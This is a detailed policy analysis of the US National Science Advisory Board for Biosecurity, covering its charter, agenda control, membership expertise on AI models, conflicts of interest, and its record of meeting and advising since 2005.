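The board's limited legal powers are a poor reason to replace it, because any other adviser would have the same limits. Its restriction to biomedical research is a better reason, because the restriction comes from Congress. A health secretary may not have the legal authority to remove it simply by leaving it out of the board's next charter.

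## Who decides what the board works on and when it meets?

Federal officials write the board's questions, call its meetings and choose its members. The members decide how to answer and can reach conclusions that officials dislike, but they cannot take up a subject on their own, even if they think it is urgent. This restriction is a bigger obstacle to advice on AI than the wording of the mandate, because even a board with clear authority to advise on chatbots would have to wait for officials to convene it.

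### Who sets the questions

The board's work normally starts with a charge, which can come from outside the health department. In one charge on NIH's page, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council formally requested a review of the government's policies on dual-use research.

Officials delivered that request in February 2022, at an online meeting that lasted just over an hour, according to NSABB's minutes. The board had received a narrower charge in January 2020 and then paused its work because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lawrence Tabak, then acting director of NIH, told the meeting that the charge was now broader. Lyric Jorgenson, NIH's acting head of science policy, set out a timetable that ended in December. Mark Denison, an infectious-disease specialist at Vanderbilt University, said the timetable was tight.

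Members then asked what the charge covered. Pamela Silver, a biologist at Harvard, asked whether they would review how agencies had approved individual dual-use grants. Gerald Parker, the chair, said they would assess the policies as a whole, because an advisory body did not need to examine single grants. Karmella Haynes asked whether the board could consider how to rebuild trust between scientists and the public. Parker was more receptive to this and pointed to the listening sessions in the plan.

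The members had some room to interpret the charge, but Silver's question was a good one, because whether a policy works depends partly on how officials apply it, and the board was not going to check that. A board working on AI in the same way could recommend that developers test their models without looking at any company's results.

The charter's wording on whether the board must wait for a request has changed over time. A version that HHS had online in January 2009 describes the board's purpose simply as providing "advice, guidance, and leadership" on the oversight of dual-use research. By 2012 HHS had added the words "as requested", and it kept them in the 2016 charter. The general duty in the April 2024 charter omits them and says the board "shall provide" advice on federally supported dual-use research. On paper, the board can now advise on such research, including research that uses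 AI models, without being asked. NIH's page nevertheless says the board addresses issues "at the request of the United States Government", which is accurate in practice because the members cannot meet unless an official lets them.

### Who calls the meetings

That official is the designated federal officer, an NIH employee whom NIH's director assigns to the board. In 2022 the officer was Jessica Tucker, acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy. That office also provides the board's staff. Her superior, Jorgenson, was one of the two officials who presented the charge.

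The charter gives the officer these powers:

- to call or approve every meeting of the board and its working groups;
- to prepare and approve every agenda;
- to adjourn a meeting when that is in the public interest;
- to chair a meeting, if the official to whom the board reports so directs;
- to set up subcommittees and working groups.

The officer must also attend every meeting, so the board cannot work if the officer does not act. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, note that the act forbids a committee to meet in the officer's absence.

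The charter estimates "approximately three" meetings in a fiscal year, but the same sentence says that the officer will call them "on an as-needed basis". The lack of meetings since November 2024 therefore probably does not breach the charter. Officials cannot blame procedure for the gap either. The current federal regulations, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), normally require an agency to give the public only seven days' notice of a meeting and allow it to meet online.

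Members can do limited work without a formal meeting. The regulations allow two or more of them to gather information, do research and analyse issues in preparation for a public session, as long as they do not deliberate. The five remaining members could, for instance, collect and analyse the published safety tests of biological AI models together, but they could not agree on a recommendation. They could also publish an article under their own names. It might be influential, but it would not be the board's advice, and no official would have to respond to it as such.

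Federal regulations require the designated federal officer to approve an advisory committee's agenda unless the committee advises the President. The board advises the health secretary and NIH, so the officer must approve its agenda.

### Who chooses the members

The health secretary appoints the voting members and names the chair. The charter sets no minimum number of members, so a secretary can leave seats empty indefinitely. Under the general federal rule, committee members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them unless a statute or another founding authority provides otherwise. The board's charter sets terms of up to four years and does not protect members from earlier removal.

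The terms of the five remaining members may already be over. All five were on the board by February 2022, so a four-year term would have ended by February 2026 unless the secretary reappointed them. The charter lets members stay on until the secretary appoints successors. This keeps the board from emptying when terms expire, but it also means that a secretary could replace all five, including Levinson, without dismissing anyone.

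The best-known use of the appointment power came in 2014. *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014), an article in the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report, reported, citing *Science*, that officials were replacing half the members, including some of the most experienced. The board had not met since November 2012. According to the newsletter, officials had "effectively sidelined" it after a dispute over experiments that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals.

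There is little evidence that officials replaced the members as punishment. Any board with limited terms has to replace people eventually, and the officials were also reviving this one. Vence's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity* reported in July 2014 that they were convening the new members after a series of safety failures at government laboratories. On 16 October the White House opened a review of gain-of-function research, with the board as its official adviser, and the board met six days later.

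Whatever the motive, officials chose the new members first, then the question, then the date. The replacements had to advise on risky virus experiments, the subject of the 2012 dispute, without several colleagues who had been through it. A secretary who revived the AI charge today could do much the same. New members who knew more about AI might improve the board, but the secretary alone would choose them.

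### A fifth of one employee's time

The charter estimates that supporting the board takes about one working day of staff time a week (0.2 of a staff year), at a cost of $43,539. Members' pay, travel and other operating costs add $147,127, for a total of roughly $191,000 a year.

Health department officials approved these figures in April 2024, seven months before the board received the AI charge, so they did not budget for that work. The figures are estimates, and NIH could spend more. But someone with one day a week to publish notices, arrange travel and prepare minutes will have little time left to research the charge's seven areas.

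The board has no staff of its own, so NIH can slow its work without giving it any instruction, by assigning too few people to help. The board would also have to ask NIH for money to have an outside laboratory test an AI model. Without such a test, members would have to rely on whatever information companies, other agencies and academics chose to give them.

### Has the charter expired?

The board's April 2024 charter was due to expire on 7 April 2026 unless officials renewed it. A lapse would not abolish the board, because Congress has required it to exist since December 2022. Before then it was easier to abolish. The 2016 HHS charter describes the board as "authorized" by law, which in federal practice usually means that an agency may shut a committee down. The 2024 charter uses "required" instead, which usually means that only Congress can do so.

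Under the eCFR rules, no committee may "meet or take any action" until an official files its charter. Without one, the board could not vote, adopt a report or send advice to the secretary. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that the General Services Administration, which oversees federal committees, classes a permanent statutory committee without a charter as "administratively inactive". The members would presumably keep their seats and could keep reading and writing as individuals.

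It is uncertain whether officials renewed the charter in April 2026, but some signs suggest they did not. On 1 September NIH's page still carried the 2024 text, although under the rules the designated federal officer should keep a committee's charter on its website. The health department was renewing other charters. NIH (2026) announced in March that it would renew the charter of a cancer research committee on 14 April. ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*, from the department's preparedness agency, shows that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed a new charter for another statutory board, which officials filed on 14 August and put online.

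The Federal Register may no longer show whether the board's charter has been renewed. NIH's *Notice of Charter Renewal* (2014) announced a two-year renewal from 7 April 2014, and NIH (2016) and NIH (2018) gave the same day in April for the next two renewals. But current rules require such notices only for committees that an agency is free to abolish, and the board is no longer one of these. NIH could therefore have renewed the charter without announcing it, so a missing notice doesn't show that the charter lapsed. The government's committee database should record a renewal, though agencies supply their own entries and do not all do so in the same way.

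If the charter has lapsed, officials could renew it quickly. Before renewing a committee that an agency could abolish, officials must explain in writing why it is essential and why no other source can supply the advice, but they can skip this step for a committee that Congress requires. The secretary would approve a new charter, and staff would file it with Congress, the Library of Congress and two oversight offices. A lapse of months would therefore suggest that nobody in charge wanted the board to meet.

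### Other health committees since 2025

The board is one of many health committees that have lost members or meetings, or been terminated, since President Trump returned to office. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* counted 273 advisory committees at the health department in January 2025. The department terminated 75 of them that year, including 49 at NIH. Public Citizen is an advocacy group and calls the changes part of an "assault on science", but it took its information from news reports, official notices and the government's committee database.

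Most of the 49 NIH committees judged grant applications, so fewer sources of policy advice disappeared than the total suggests. But one of the committees, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, worked in a field close to the board's. It dated from the 1970s and discussed the safety and ethics of emerging biotechnologies in public. Besides the board, it would have been a natural place to take questions about AI-enabled biology. The department ended it in June 2025 to save money, according to the database. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told its final meeting that ending it did not mean he was less committed to seeking advice.

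A Public Citizen report by Abrams (2026) lists the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity as neither terminated nor inactive. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that an executive order cannot terminate a committee that Congress has required, so the board's statute may have protected it. But the classification may be unreliable. It is based on a list of committees from October 2025, six months before the board's charter was due to expire, and the same table gives the board's founding year as 1962, some four decades too early.

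Officials can also stop a committee without terminating it. In July 2025 NIH renewed the charter of the committee that advises its director (Seger, 2025, *Administration Takes Steps to Restructure Key NIH Advisory Committees*), but *Science* found that all ten members had lost their places. NIH had announced no replacements by February 2026, which left the committee unable to give advice. The National Science Board, which helps to run the National Science Foundation, lost all its members in April 2026 (Zeitzer, 2026, *FASEB Issues Statement Commenting on Dismissal of National Science Board*). The biosecurity board still has five members but may have no charter, and it cannot give advice without one.

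The closest parallel is probably the department's advisory council on Alzheimer's disease. The council did not hold two meetings planned for 2025, although its subcommittees kept working, and by October the council had only one member. In January 2026, Secretary Kennedy appointed a new chair and ten new members. He could revive the biosecurity board in the same way, with members he chooses, and the law would not require him to explain the delay.

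Officials can get advice without a formal committee. The Food and Drug Administration held six "expert panels" between May 2025 and February 2026, on subjects from talc to food allergies, outside the rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. At the panel on hormone treatment for menopause, the public could not testify or see the background papers, and the agency recorded no conflict-of-interest statements. The act does not cover groups whose members give only individual advice, so health officials could assemble a similar panel on AI and biology within weeks. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had picked the experts to suit a decision already made.

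### The case for official control

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, putting civil servants in charge of advisory committees, because the committees had multiplied and many worked out of public view. A Senate report at the time warned that they could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest" on decision-makers. When a named official has to approve the agenda and attend the meeting, the public knows whom to hold responsible for how a committee spends its time. The danger that worried Congress also exists in AI, because if the board chose its own topics, members who worked for AI companies could steer it towards ones that suited their employers.

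Officials are also more likely to use advice they have asked for. The review that began in October 2014 led to new federal guidance on enhanced pathogens in 2017, and the government drew on the board's work to write it. Officials could easily have left an unrequested report on the same subject unread.

But this defence works only if officials know what to ask, and they may not, because the technology changes so quickly. They may also prefer not to ask. An outside board could usefully examine whether the July 2026 policy is right to leave most computational research unrestricted, but the administration that wrote the policy would have to ask it to.

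The federal rules require the head of an agency to make sure that neither the appointing official nor any special interest inappropriately influences a committee's advice. This requirement protects the members' conclusions on a question they are already working on, but it doesn't give them a way to raise a new one.

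## Do the board's members have the expertise to judge AI models?

In September 2026, the board's members did not have the expertise to judge AI models. The five voting members could help judge what a laboratory might do with a model's output, but none held a post in machine learning or in testing AI models. The membership rules let the health secretary appoint AI specialists at any time, and he had up to twenty empty seats to fill.

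### Who may sit on the board

The U.S. Code calls for voting members with expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security, and in "other fields" that the secretary considers appropriate. The 2024 charter on NIH's page caps the number of voting members at 25 and suggests 21 more fields or perspectives. The list does not mention computer science, statistics or AI. Many of the suggested fields are branches of biology and medicine, such as virology, epidemiology and plant health. Others include intelligence, export controls, pharmaceutical production, scientific publishing and health physics (radiation protection).

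The omission is largely due to the list's age. The board's website gave nearly the same list in 2008, when few people expected software to design a virus. The charter leaves the list open-ended, so the secretary could appoint a machine-learning researcher without amending it. But officials presumably use the list when they look for candidates, and nothing in it would prompt them to consider computer scientists.

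### The five who remain

Rachel Levinson, the chair, works on research policy at Arizona State University. Shannon Benjamin works in environmental health and safety at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Karmella Haynes is a biomedical engineer at Georgia Tech and Emory University. Syra Madad leads the special pathogens programme of New York City's public hospitals, and Dennis Metzger is an emeritus professor of immunology at Albany Medical College.

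A job title is weak evidence of what someone knows, and Haynes has more contact with computing than hers suggests. She engineers proteins that switch genes on by reading the packaging around DNA. Her group then uses bioinformatics to measure the effect on thousands of genes at once, according to Georgia Tech's *Karmella Haynes*. A 2019 NIH grant funded her to develop "computational tools" as well as proteins for cancer research, according to *Karmella Haynes*, a profile from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

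Still, this is quite different from building or testing AI models. Emory University School of Medicine's *Karmella Haynes* lists more than 40 publications between 2004 and 2024, and none has machine learning in its title. The closest to computer science is probably a 2008 paper on engineering bacteria to solve a mathematical sorting puzzle. A paper can use machine learning without naming it in the title. But *Karmella Haynes Leads Exploration of the Genome's Dark Regions* (Grillo, 2023) reports that when Haynes put together a $2.1 million project on little-understood parts of the genome, the team included a computational biologist, Tian Hong of the University of Tennessee.

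Madad is an epidemiologist who specialises in preparing for infectious disease, according to the Belfer Center's *Syra Madad*. In June 2024 NYC Health + Hospitals (2024) made her its first chief biopreparedness officer, though the board's roster still did not show the promotion two years later. She also has a faculty post at a Boston University centre that is building a large language model to spot and summarise disease outbreaks, but the project description, Boston University's *EAGER*, lists three other people as its investigators.

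The other three have careers in policy or laboratories. Levinson spent twenty-five years in national science policy, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Rachel Levinson, MA*, and co-led the board's AI working group, so she knows the policy questions well. Benjamin used to work on safety in Boston University's high-containment laboratories. Metzger chaired a department of immunology and microbial disease. Any of them may have learned a good deal about AI, as many scientists have since 2022, but nothing in their posts suggests they could check a developer's technical claims.

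### Did the larger board have AI specialists?

The board's voting members in 2022 did not have this expertise. NSABB minutes from February of that year list sixteen people, including a paediatric infectious-disease specialist, a retired vaccine executive, a former White House biodefence adviser and a specialist in agricultural biosecurity. None had a post in computer science, nor did any of the 22 voting members on a roster from NSABB (2016).

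The member closest to the subject was Alex John London, a Carnegie Mellon philosopher who also joined the AI working group and now holds a chair in ethics and computational technologies. His biography in the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* lists his board service as 2020 to 2025, so he left after the board had received its AI charge, when his expertise was most useful to it.

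His departure also left the board without anyone whose main post is in ethics, one of the five fields that Congress named. No voting member obviously represents national security either. It is debatable whether the statute requires a member from each field or only a suitable mixture, but five people could hardly cover the range that Congress had in mind. The board also has no member whose post is in virology, which is a more surprising gap for a biosecurity board than AI.

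The AI working group was better equipped to judge models because it included Su-In Lee and T. M. Murali, who came from computer science departments. Neither appears on the board's roster for 2022 or 2026. Under the charter, a working group may include outsiders, and all its members may vote on its decisions, but the full board must then deliberate on the result. Biologists and policy specialists would therefore have decided whether to adopt anything Lee and Murali wrote about model testing.

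### The government's non-voting members

Federal departments send ex officio members, who may speak but not vote. The statute requires at least one from each of eight bodies: the departments of health, defence, agriculture, homeland security, energy and state, the White House science office, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Department of Commerce is not on the list, although its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the government's AI testing body.

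The secretary may invite other departments to provide ex officio members. In 2016, one of the board's 18 ex officio members was Jason Boehm, who directed NIST's programme coordination office. By September 2026 the board listed 11, none of them from NIST or any other part of the Commerce Department. The FBI's weapons-of-mass-destruction specialist was no longer listed either.

Expertise in AI matters because the 2024 charge asked the board to build on NIST's guidance for AI developers. NSABB's agenda for the meeting that launched the work listed no speakers from NIST. The eleven ex officio members include people who could help, such as the chief scientist of the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and the White House science office's deputy director for national security. An employee of the AI testing body could probably explain more about a particular model than any of them,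 and the secretary could offer that person a seat without asking Congress.

### A worked example: should a genome model be public?

Suppose a university group trains a genome model, a successor to Evo 2, and wants to put the weights online. The group left the genomes of viruses that infect people out of the training data, and its tests suggest that the finished model performs poorly on them. NIH asks the board whether the group should release the weights.

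The members would first want to know whether removing the human virus sequences had worked. If the group deleted sequences by their labels, it would have missed any that a database had mislabelled, and it could have missed fragments of human viruses in samples from sewage or animals. A bioinformatician could search for these, but a virologist would have to decide whether they matter and whether the model could learn much the same things from closely related animal viruses that the group had left in.

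Testers often have a biological AI model score mutations in a viral protein, then compare the scores with laboratory measurements. If the two barely match, the model may be unable to predict the mutations' effects, or the testers may have used it badly. Someone experienced in AI evaluation could find out which by trying other ways of using the model, but might not know what a close match would mean. For example, a model could accurately predict which mutations keep a protein stable and still be useless for predicting how a virus spreads.

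Even an honest, well-run test covers only the model as its developers release it. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, and could use the viral genomes that the developers removed. The board would need an estimate of how many genomes, how much computing power and what level of skill it would take to restore the missing ability. A machine-learning engineer could make a rough guess, but the best evidence would come from trying it, which takes money and computers that the board does not have.

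A restored model still produces only sequences. Somebody would have to obtain the DNA, assemble it and get a working virus to grow, and most designs would probably fail. King and colleagues tested nearly 300 AI-designed bacteriophage genomes, and only sixteen produced working viruses. Phages are also much simpler and safer to work with than most viruses that infect people. Virologists and laboratory safety officers are the right people to judge how far these difficulties protect the public. Intelligence officers would know more about whether anyone is likely to try to make such a virus.

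Finally, the board would have to consider what the world would lose if the weights stayed private. The model might help design vaccines, or phages that kill drug-resistant bacteria. Drug developers and doctors could estimate how useful it would be, and an ethicist could help weigh a likely benefit to patients against a small chance of a catastrophe. They would also need to ask whether scientists could get most of the benefit through a controlled online service, without downloading the model.

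| Judgement | Suitable experts | Voting members in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the training data contain | Bioinformatician, virologist | Haynes, in part |
| What the safety tests show | AI evaluation specialist, virologist | None evident |
| How easily someone could restore removed abilities | Machine-learning engineer | None evident |
| What a laboratory would still have to do | Virologist, biosafety officer | Benjamin on safety; Metzger, in part |
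| Whether anyone is likely to misuse it | Intelligence or law enforcement officer | None evident; ex officio members could help |
| What the public would gain from release | Drug developer, doctor, ethicist | Haynes and Madad, in part |

These judgements depend on one another. If the laboratory work is close to impossible for anyone but a government, the ease of fine-tuning matters less. If fine-tuning is easy, the developers' careful filtering provides little protection, and a board that did not understand this might recommend releasing a model because it had been filtered. Equally, an engineer who sees a model regain a high score may wrongly assume that a weapon is close.

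Other requests would need different experts. The US AI Safety Institute's list of relevant tools, published in the Federal Register, also includes software that designs small molecules, assembles genomes or simulates experiments. A toxicologist would be essential for judging software that designs small molecules, but of little use for judging software that assembles genomes. Even with all 25 seats filled, the board could not include a specialist in every relevant field.

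### Would briefings be enough?

Levinson seems to have expected the board to consult experts on subjects its members didn't know well. In the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's announcement of her appointment, she spoke of "being informed by experts in AI". The charter allows for ad hoc consultants, who advise working groups without voting. Advisory committees routinely consult people this way, and it would be odd to require this board's members to have all the expertise themselves.

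There is also a good case for keeping biologists in the majority. Using a model to cause an outbreak would still require laboratory work, however well the model scored on benchmarks, and people who overestimate AI's danger in biology have often never tried to grow a virus. For the genome model, a virologist's opinion of the laboratory work could settle the question of risk, whatever the engineers found.

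The National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use* offers some evidence about how to combine expertise in biology and AI. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and founding member of the biosecurity board, co-chaired the study's twelve-member committee. The committee also included Jens Kuhn, who works on highly virulent viruses at a maximum-containment laboratory, and computer scientists such as Suman Jana of Columbia University and Amarda Shehu of George Mason University. Another member, Heidi Howard, led Google DeepMind's tests of whether its language models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

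This committee had far more AI expertise than the biosecurity board, and it still asked for briefings. Its report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), includes an agenda listing a session on 13 August 2024 with John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington. Later that day the committee heard from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, and held a panel on how pathogens cause disease. Briefings are clearly useful, but the committee used them to add to what its members already knew.

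Other organisers have also brought together experts from different fields. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, convened more than 50 people from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. One of its two working groups dealt with safeguards and managed access for biological design tools, which is close to what officials had asked the board to study. IAP's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024) describes a two-stage trial for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Participants in an open online meeting framed the questions, and a smaller group of 38 people from 32 countries, with varied expertise, then discussed them in person in Trieste.

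These examples show that mixed panels are practical to assemble, and that people who set out to study AI and biology rarely leave out AI specialists. They do not prove that mixed panels give better advice. Nobody seems to have given the same AI question to a mixed panel and to a well-briefed panel of biologists, and organisers may choose varied members partly because it looks fair.

Bruce Wittmann's work is more direct evidence for combining the skills. Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who serves with London on the newer National Academies committee, trained in both machine learning and laboratory protein engineering. He then led research into how AI protein design tools create weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, and helped develop better screening. Finding such a problem requires knowing both what the design tools can change in a protein and what the screening software looks for. A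 biologist who didn't know what the design tools can change might never have thought to ask for a briefing.

Briefings also work badly when the experts disagree. If Brian Hie, the creator of Evo 2, told the board that existing pathogens were the greater danger, and a safety researcher replied that fine-tuning his model was alarmingly cheap, the members would have to decide whom to believe. Unless the board included a machine-learning specialist who could help examine the researcher's experiment, they could only compare the two experts' reputations.

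The board's record on computing is short and doesn't show whether its members can judge AI models. None of the sixteen members in February 2022 was a computer scientist. But the board's draft advice in January 2023, to leave in silico research out of dual-use review for the time being, was reasonable then, and many AI researchers would have agreed with it. Less than two years later, the government asked the board to revisit the question.

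For the genome model, consultants could probably search the training data and do much of the work on benefits. The tests and the fine-tuning are harder to delegate, because the board's recommendation depends on how much its members trust the results. Two or three voting members who had evaluated models themselves would help a great deal with both.

### Conflicts of interest

The best candidates often work for the companies whose products the board would judge. Howard, for example, runs biological safety tests for Google DeepMind. Few people could be better qualified to interpret a developer's tests, but she would have an obvious conflict of interest if the model were Google's.

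She was not unusual on that committee, where six of the twelve members have a present or past tie to Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, according to their National Academies biographies. Two worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and the others' ties range from consulting to a research award. Universities also build models, and the committee's other co-chair, Lynda Stuart, directed the University of Washington institute where Baker, one of the experts who briefed the committee, develops protein design tools.

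Voting members of the biosecurity board are "special government employees", a legal status for outsiders who work part-time for the government, and they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. At the February 2022 meeting, NIH's Jessica Tucker reminded them to disclose personal, professional and financial conflicts of interest, according to the board's minutes. Members should withdraw from the discussion of any issue that could affect their interests, or even appear to.

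The present board could face this problem soon after taking up AI. Benjamin works for Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots carried out the experiments that GPT-5 designed for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Benjamin took part in that project, but a request about AI-run laboratories would directly concern Ginkgo's business, and recusal might be prudent. The board would then have to answer without its only specialist in laboratory safety.

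Recusals would also affect a board of five more than a board of 25, which could lose several members to conflicts of interest with little effect. Under the charter, a quorum is a majority of the members eligible to vote, and recused members aren't counted. If one of the five were recused, three of the remaining four would be a quorum. If two were recused, two members would be enough, although Congress expected the board to cover five fields.

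Conflicts of interest on the board predate AI. In 2016, while the board was advising on risky virus research, its members included the director of the Galveston National Laboratory, which studies dangerous pathogens. The government accepted this because people who had never worked in such a laboratory would have given worse advice. Biologists could also have an interest in the genome model, since anyone who hopes to use it in their research gains from a free release, and a check of their shareholdings would not reveal that interest.

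Another health department board, the National Biodefense Science Board, advises on preparing for biological and other threats. It reserves four of its thirteen voting seats for people from the drug, biotechnology and medical device industries. ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* says applicants must disclose financial conflicts before they can serve. The biosecurity board's charter lists "industry perspective" among its suggested fields, so a secretary could appoint someone from an AI company on similar terms.

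Whether that would be wise depends on the task. An employee of one AI company could reasonably help write general standards for testing, as long as the rest of the board had no such ties. Advice on a single model is more awkward, because the developer's own staff would have to withdraw, and a rival's staff might gain from a recommendation to delay the release or learn company secrets during the review. Both could still answer questions as consultants and leave before the members deliberate.

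The voting seats could go to academics, or to people who have tested models for the government. Stephanie Guerra, who serves with London and Wittmann on the newer National Academies committee, helped lead the federal AI testing body before moving to RAND. Few people have similar experience, and those who do have many other offers. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly once they lose access to unreleased models, so a member with no ties to any developer may be judging current models from experience with the previous year's.

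## How often and how quickly has the board given advice?

Since 2005 the board has met about once every nine months, and it has usually taken 11 to 19 months to answer a policy question. Officials have then taken more than twice as long, on average, to turn the answer into policy. The board can be quick, as in 2011, when it advised on two alarming virology papers within 40 days. But AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so even a prompt report on particular models would be out of date by the time officials acted on it.

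### The meeting record

NIH lists 28 meetings on the board's page, from 30 June 2005 to 21 November 2024. A list the board had online in 2012 includes three closed meetings that are missing from the current one.

| Year | Meetings on NIH's current list | Closed meetings missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2 | 1 |
| 2006 | 3 | 0 |
| 2007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 2 | 0 |
| 2009 | 3 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1 | 0 |
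| 2011 | 2 | 0 |
| 2012 | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 | **None** | Not known |
| 2014 | 2 | Not known |
| 2015 | 2 | Not known |
| 2016 | 3 | Not known |
| 2017 | 1 | Not known |
| 2018 | **None** | Not known |
| 2019 | **None** | Not known |
| 2020 | 1 | Not known |
| 2021 | **None** | Not known |
| 2022 | 2 | Not known |
| 2023 | 1 | Not known |
| 2024 | 1 | Not known |
| 2025 | **None** | Not known |
| 2026, to 1 September | **None** | Not known |

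The missing meetings were a teleconference on confidential information in September 2005, a national security briefing in January 2007, and the two-day meeting of March 2012 on the H5N1 bird flu papers. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* confirms that the 2012 meeting was closed. The older list stops in 2012, so the true total is 31 or more.

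Under its 2024 charter, the board is expected to meet about three times per fiscal year (October to September). Even counting closed sessions, it has met three times in a calendar year only in 2005, 2006, 2009 and 2016. It has also done so in only four fiscal years.

The board held 23 of its 28 meetings by May 2017 and only five in the nine years after that. The longest gap between meetings ran from May 2017 to January 2020, just over 32 months. Other gaps lasted 23 months from 2012 to 2014, 25 months from 2020 to 2022 (when the pandemic interrupted the board's work), and 22 months from 2023 to 2024. The gap since November 2024 had lasted a little over 21 months by 1 September 2026, so it was not yet unusual for this board. Long gaps have occurred under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden.

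The number of reports has fallen too. The NSABB documents page from 2012 lists nine, and the dated ones run from December 2006 to February 2012. In the fourteen years since, the board has produced recommendations on gain-of-function research in 2016, a panel report on a smallpox incident in 2017, and its review of research oversight in 2023.

Meetings are an imperfect measure of the board's work, because members also do a lot between meetings. In the autumn of 2011 they exchanged hundreds of emails about the H5N1 papers and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, none of which NIH counts as a meeting. But the full board has to deliberate before it can give formal advice, so it normally gives none in a year when it doesn't meet.

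### How long the board took to answer

Four of the board's tasks led to a federal policy. Its two reviews of the H5N1 papers led to decisions on publication.

| Task | Board began | Board advised | Government acted | Board's time | Government's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making dangerous pathogens from synthetic DNA | November 2005 | December 2006 | October 2010 | 13 months | 46 months |
| Framework for overseeing dual-use research | July 2006 | June 2007 | March 2012 | 11 months | 57 months |
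| H5N1 papers | 12 October 2011 | 21 November 2011 | 20 December 2011 | 40 days | 29 days |
| Revised H5N1 papers | After mid-February 2012 | 30 March 2012 | 20 April 2012 | Six weeks at most | 21 days |
| Gain-of-function research | October 2014 | May 2016 | January 2017 (White House); December 2017 (health department) | 19 months | 8 or 19 months |
| Review of research oversight | February 2022 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 13 months | 14 months |

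The four policy tasks took the board 14 months on average, but some of the starting dates are debatable. The board set up its working group on an oversight framework in July 2006, but NSABB's *Meeting Minutes April 2007* (2007) describe the result as the culmination of much of the board's work up to then. The framework took two years if measured from the board's first meeting in June 2005. The review that ended in March 2023 also had an earlier start, with a narrower charge in January 2020. Officials restarted and enlarged it in February 2022 and wanted it finished by the end of the year, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022). The board, whose members are part-time, voted on 27 January 2023, about four weeks late.

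The board seems to take much longer to report on broader questions. In *Working Group on Synthetic Genomics*, Relman (2006) sets out two subjects for the group he led. One was whether someone could use synthetic DNA to make "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that federal law controls. The other was the much wider field of synthetic biology, in which scientists design and build new biological systems. The board reported on select agents after 13 months. Its report on synthetic biology came out in April 2010, more than four years after the group started.

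The AI charge covers seven areas, so it resembles the broader of those subjects. Answering it in 13 months would be quick for the board.

The board has also finished a policy report in about half that time. In December 2008 NIH's Amy Patterson presented a charge on "personnel reliability", or checking that people with access to select agents are trustworthy. The board held a public consultation in April and met by telephone on 27 May 2009 to finish the report, five and a half months after Patterson's presentation. The working group already had preliminary findings in December, so it must have started somewhat earlier.

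Other reports from the same period took longer. Officials brought the board "new tasks" in December 2009, and reports on amateur biologists, laboratory culture and codes of conduct followed between June 2011 and February 2012. If those reports were the new tasks, they took between 18 and 26 months. None had an obvious deadline, and the board was working on several at once.

### Forty days in 2011

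The board can give advice quickly, as it did in 2011 on two unpublished manuscripts about how to make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Eight members began to receive the manuscripts on 12 October, and the whole board soon joined in. On 21 November it recommended that the journals leave out the methods and data, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The health department announced on 20 December that it accepted the advice, according to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

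The board may have been even faster in 2005. Its closed teleconference on 29 September was presumably about the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, because the papers on that work appeared in *Nature* and *Science* on 6 and 7 October.

These questions were much easier to answer quickly than the AI charge. While journals waited, the members had to advise on whether to publish completed manuscripts. They did not have to design a policy that would suit thousands of laboratories.

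The board reversed its first advice on H5N1 after about four months. In March 2012 it supported full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Relman, who voted against publishing the second paper, said he had not had enough time to assess some of the new data. Paul Keim, the acting chair, wished the board had also spent longer on the 1918 papers.

Haste was probably only part of the problem. Between the two H5N1 votes, the researchers cleared up some people's misunderstanding by explaining that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets. The board also heard that export controls and freedom-of-information laws would prevent the quick creation of a system for sharing the details with selected scientists. It could have learned both things in the autumn by asking the researchers and government lawyers, but that would have taken more than 40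 days.

### How long the government took to ask and to act

Officials took an average of 31 to 34 months to act on the four policy reports, depending on which gain-of-function document is counted. This is the longest delay that can be measured clearly from the record, and most of it comes from the two oldest cases.

The board's advice on synthetic DNA led, after nearly four years, to voluntary guidance for companies that make DNA to order. ASPR's *Reference Material and Related Resources* lists the board's report among the guidance's sources. Public consultation explains little of the wait, because officials took almost three years to produce a draft. They published it in November 2009, allowed 60 days for comments, received 22 responses and issued the final text eleven months after the draft.

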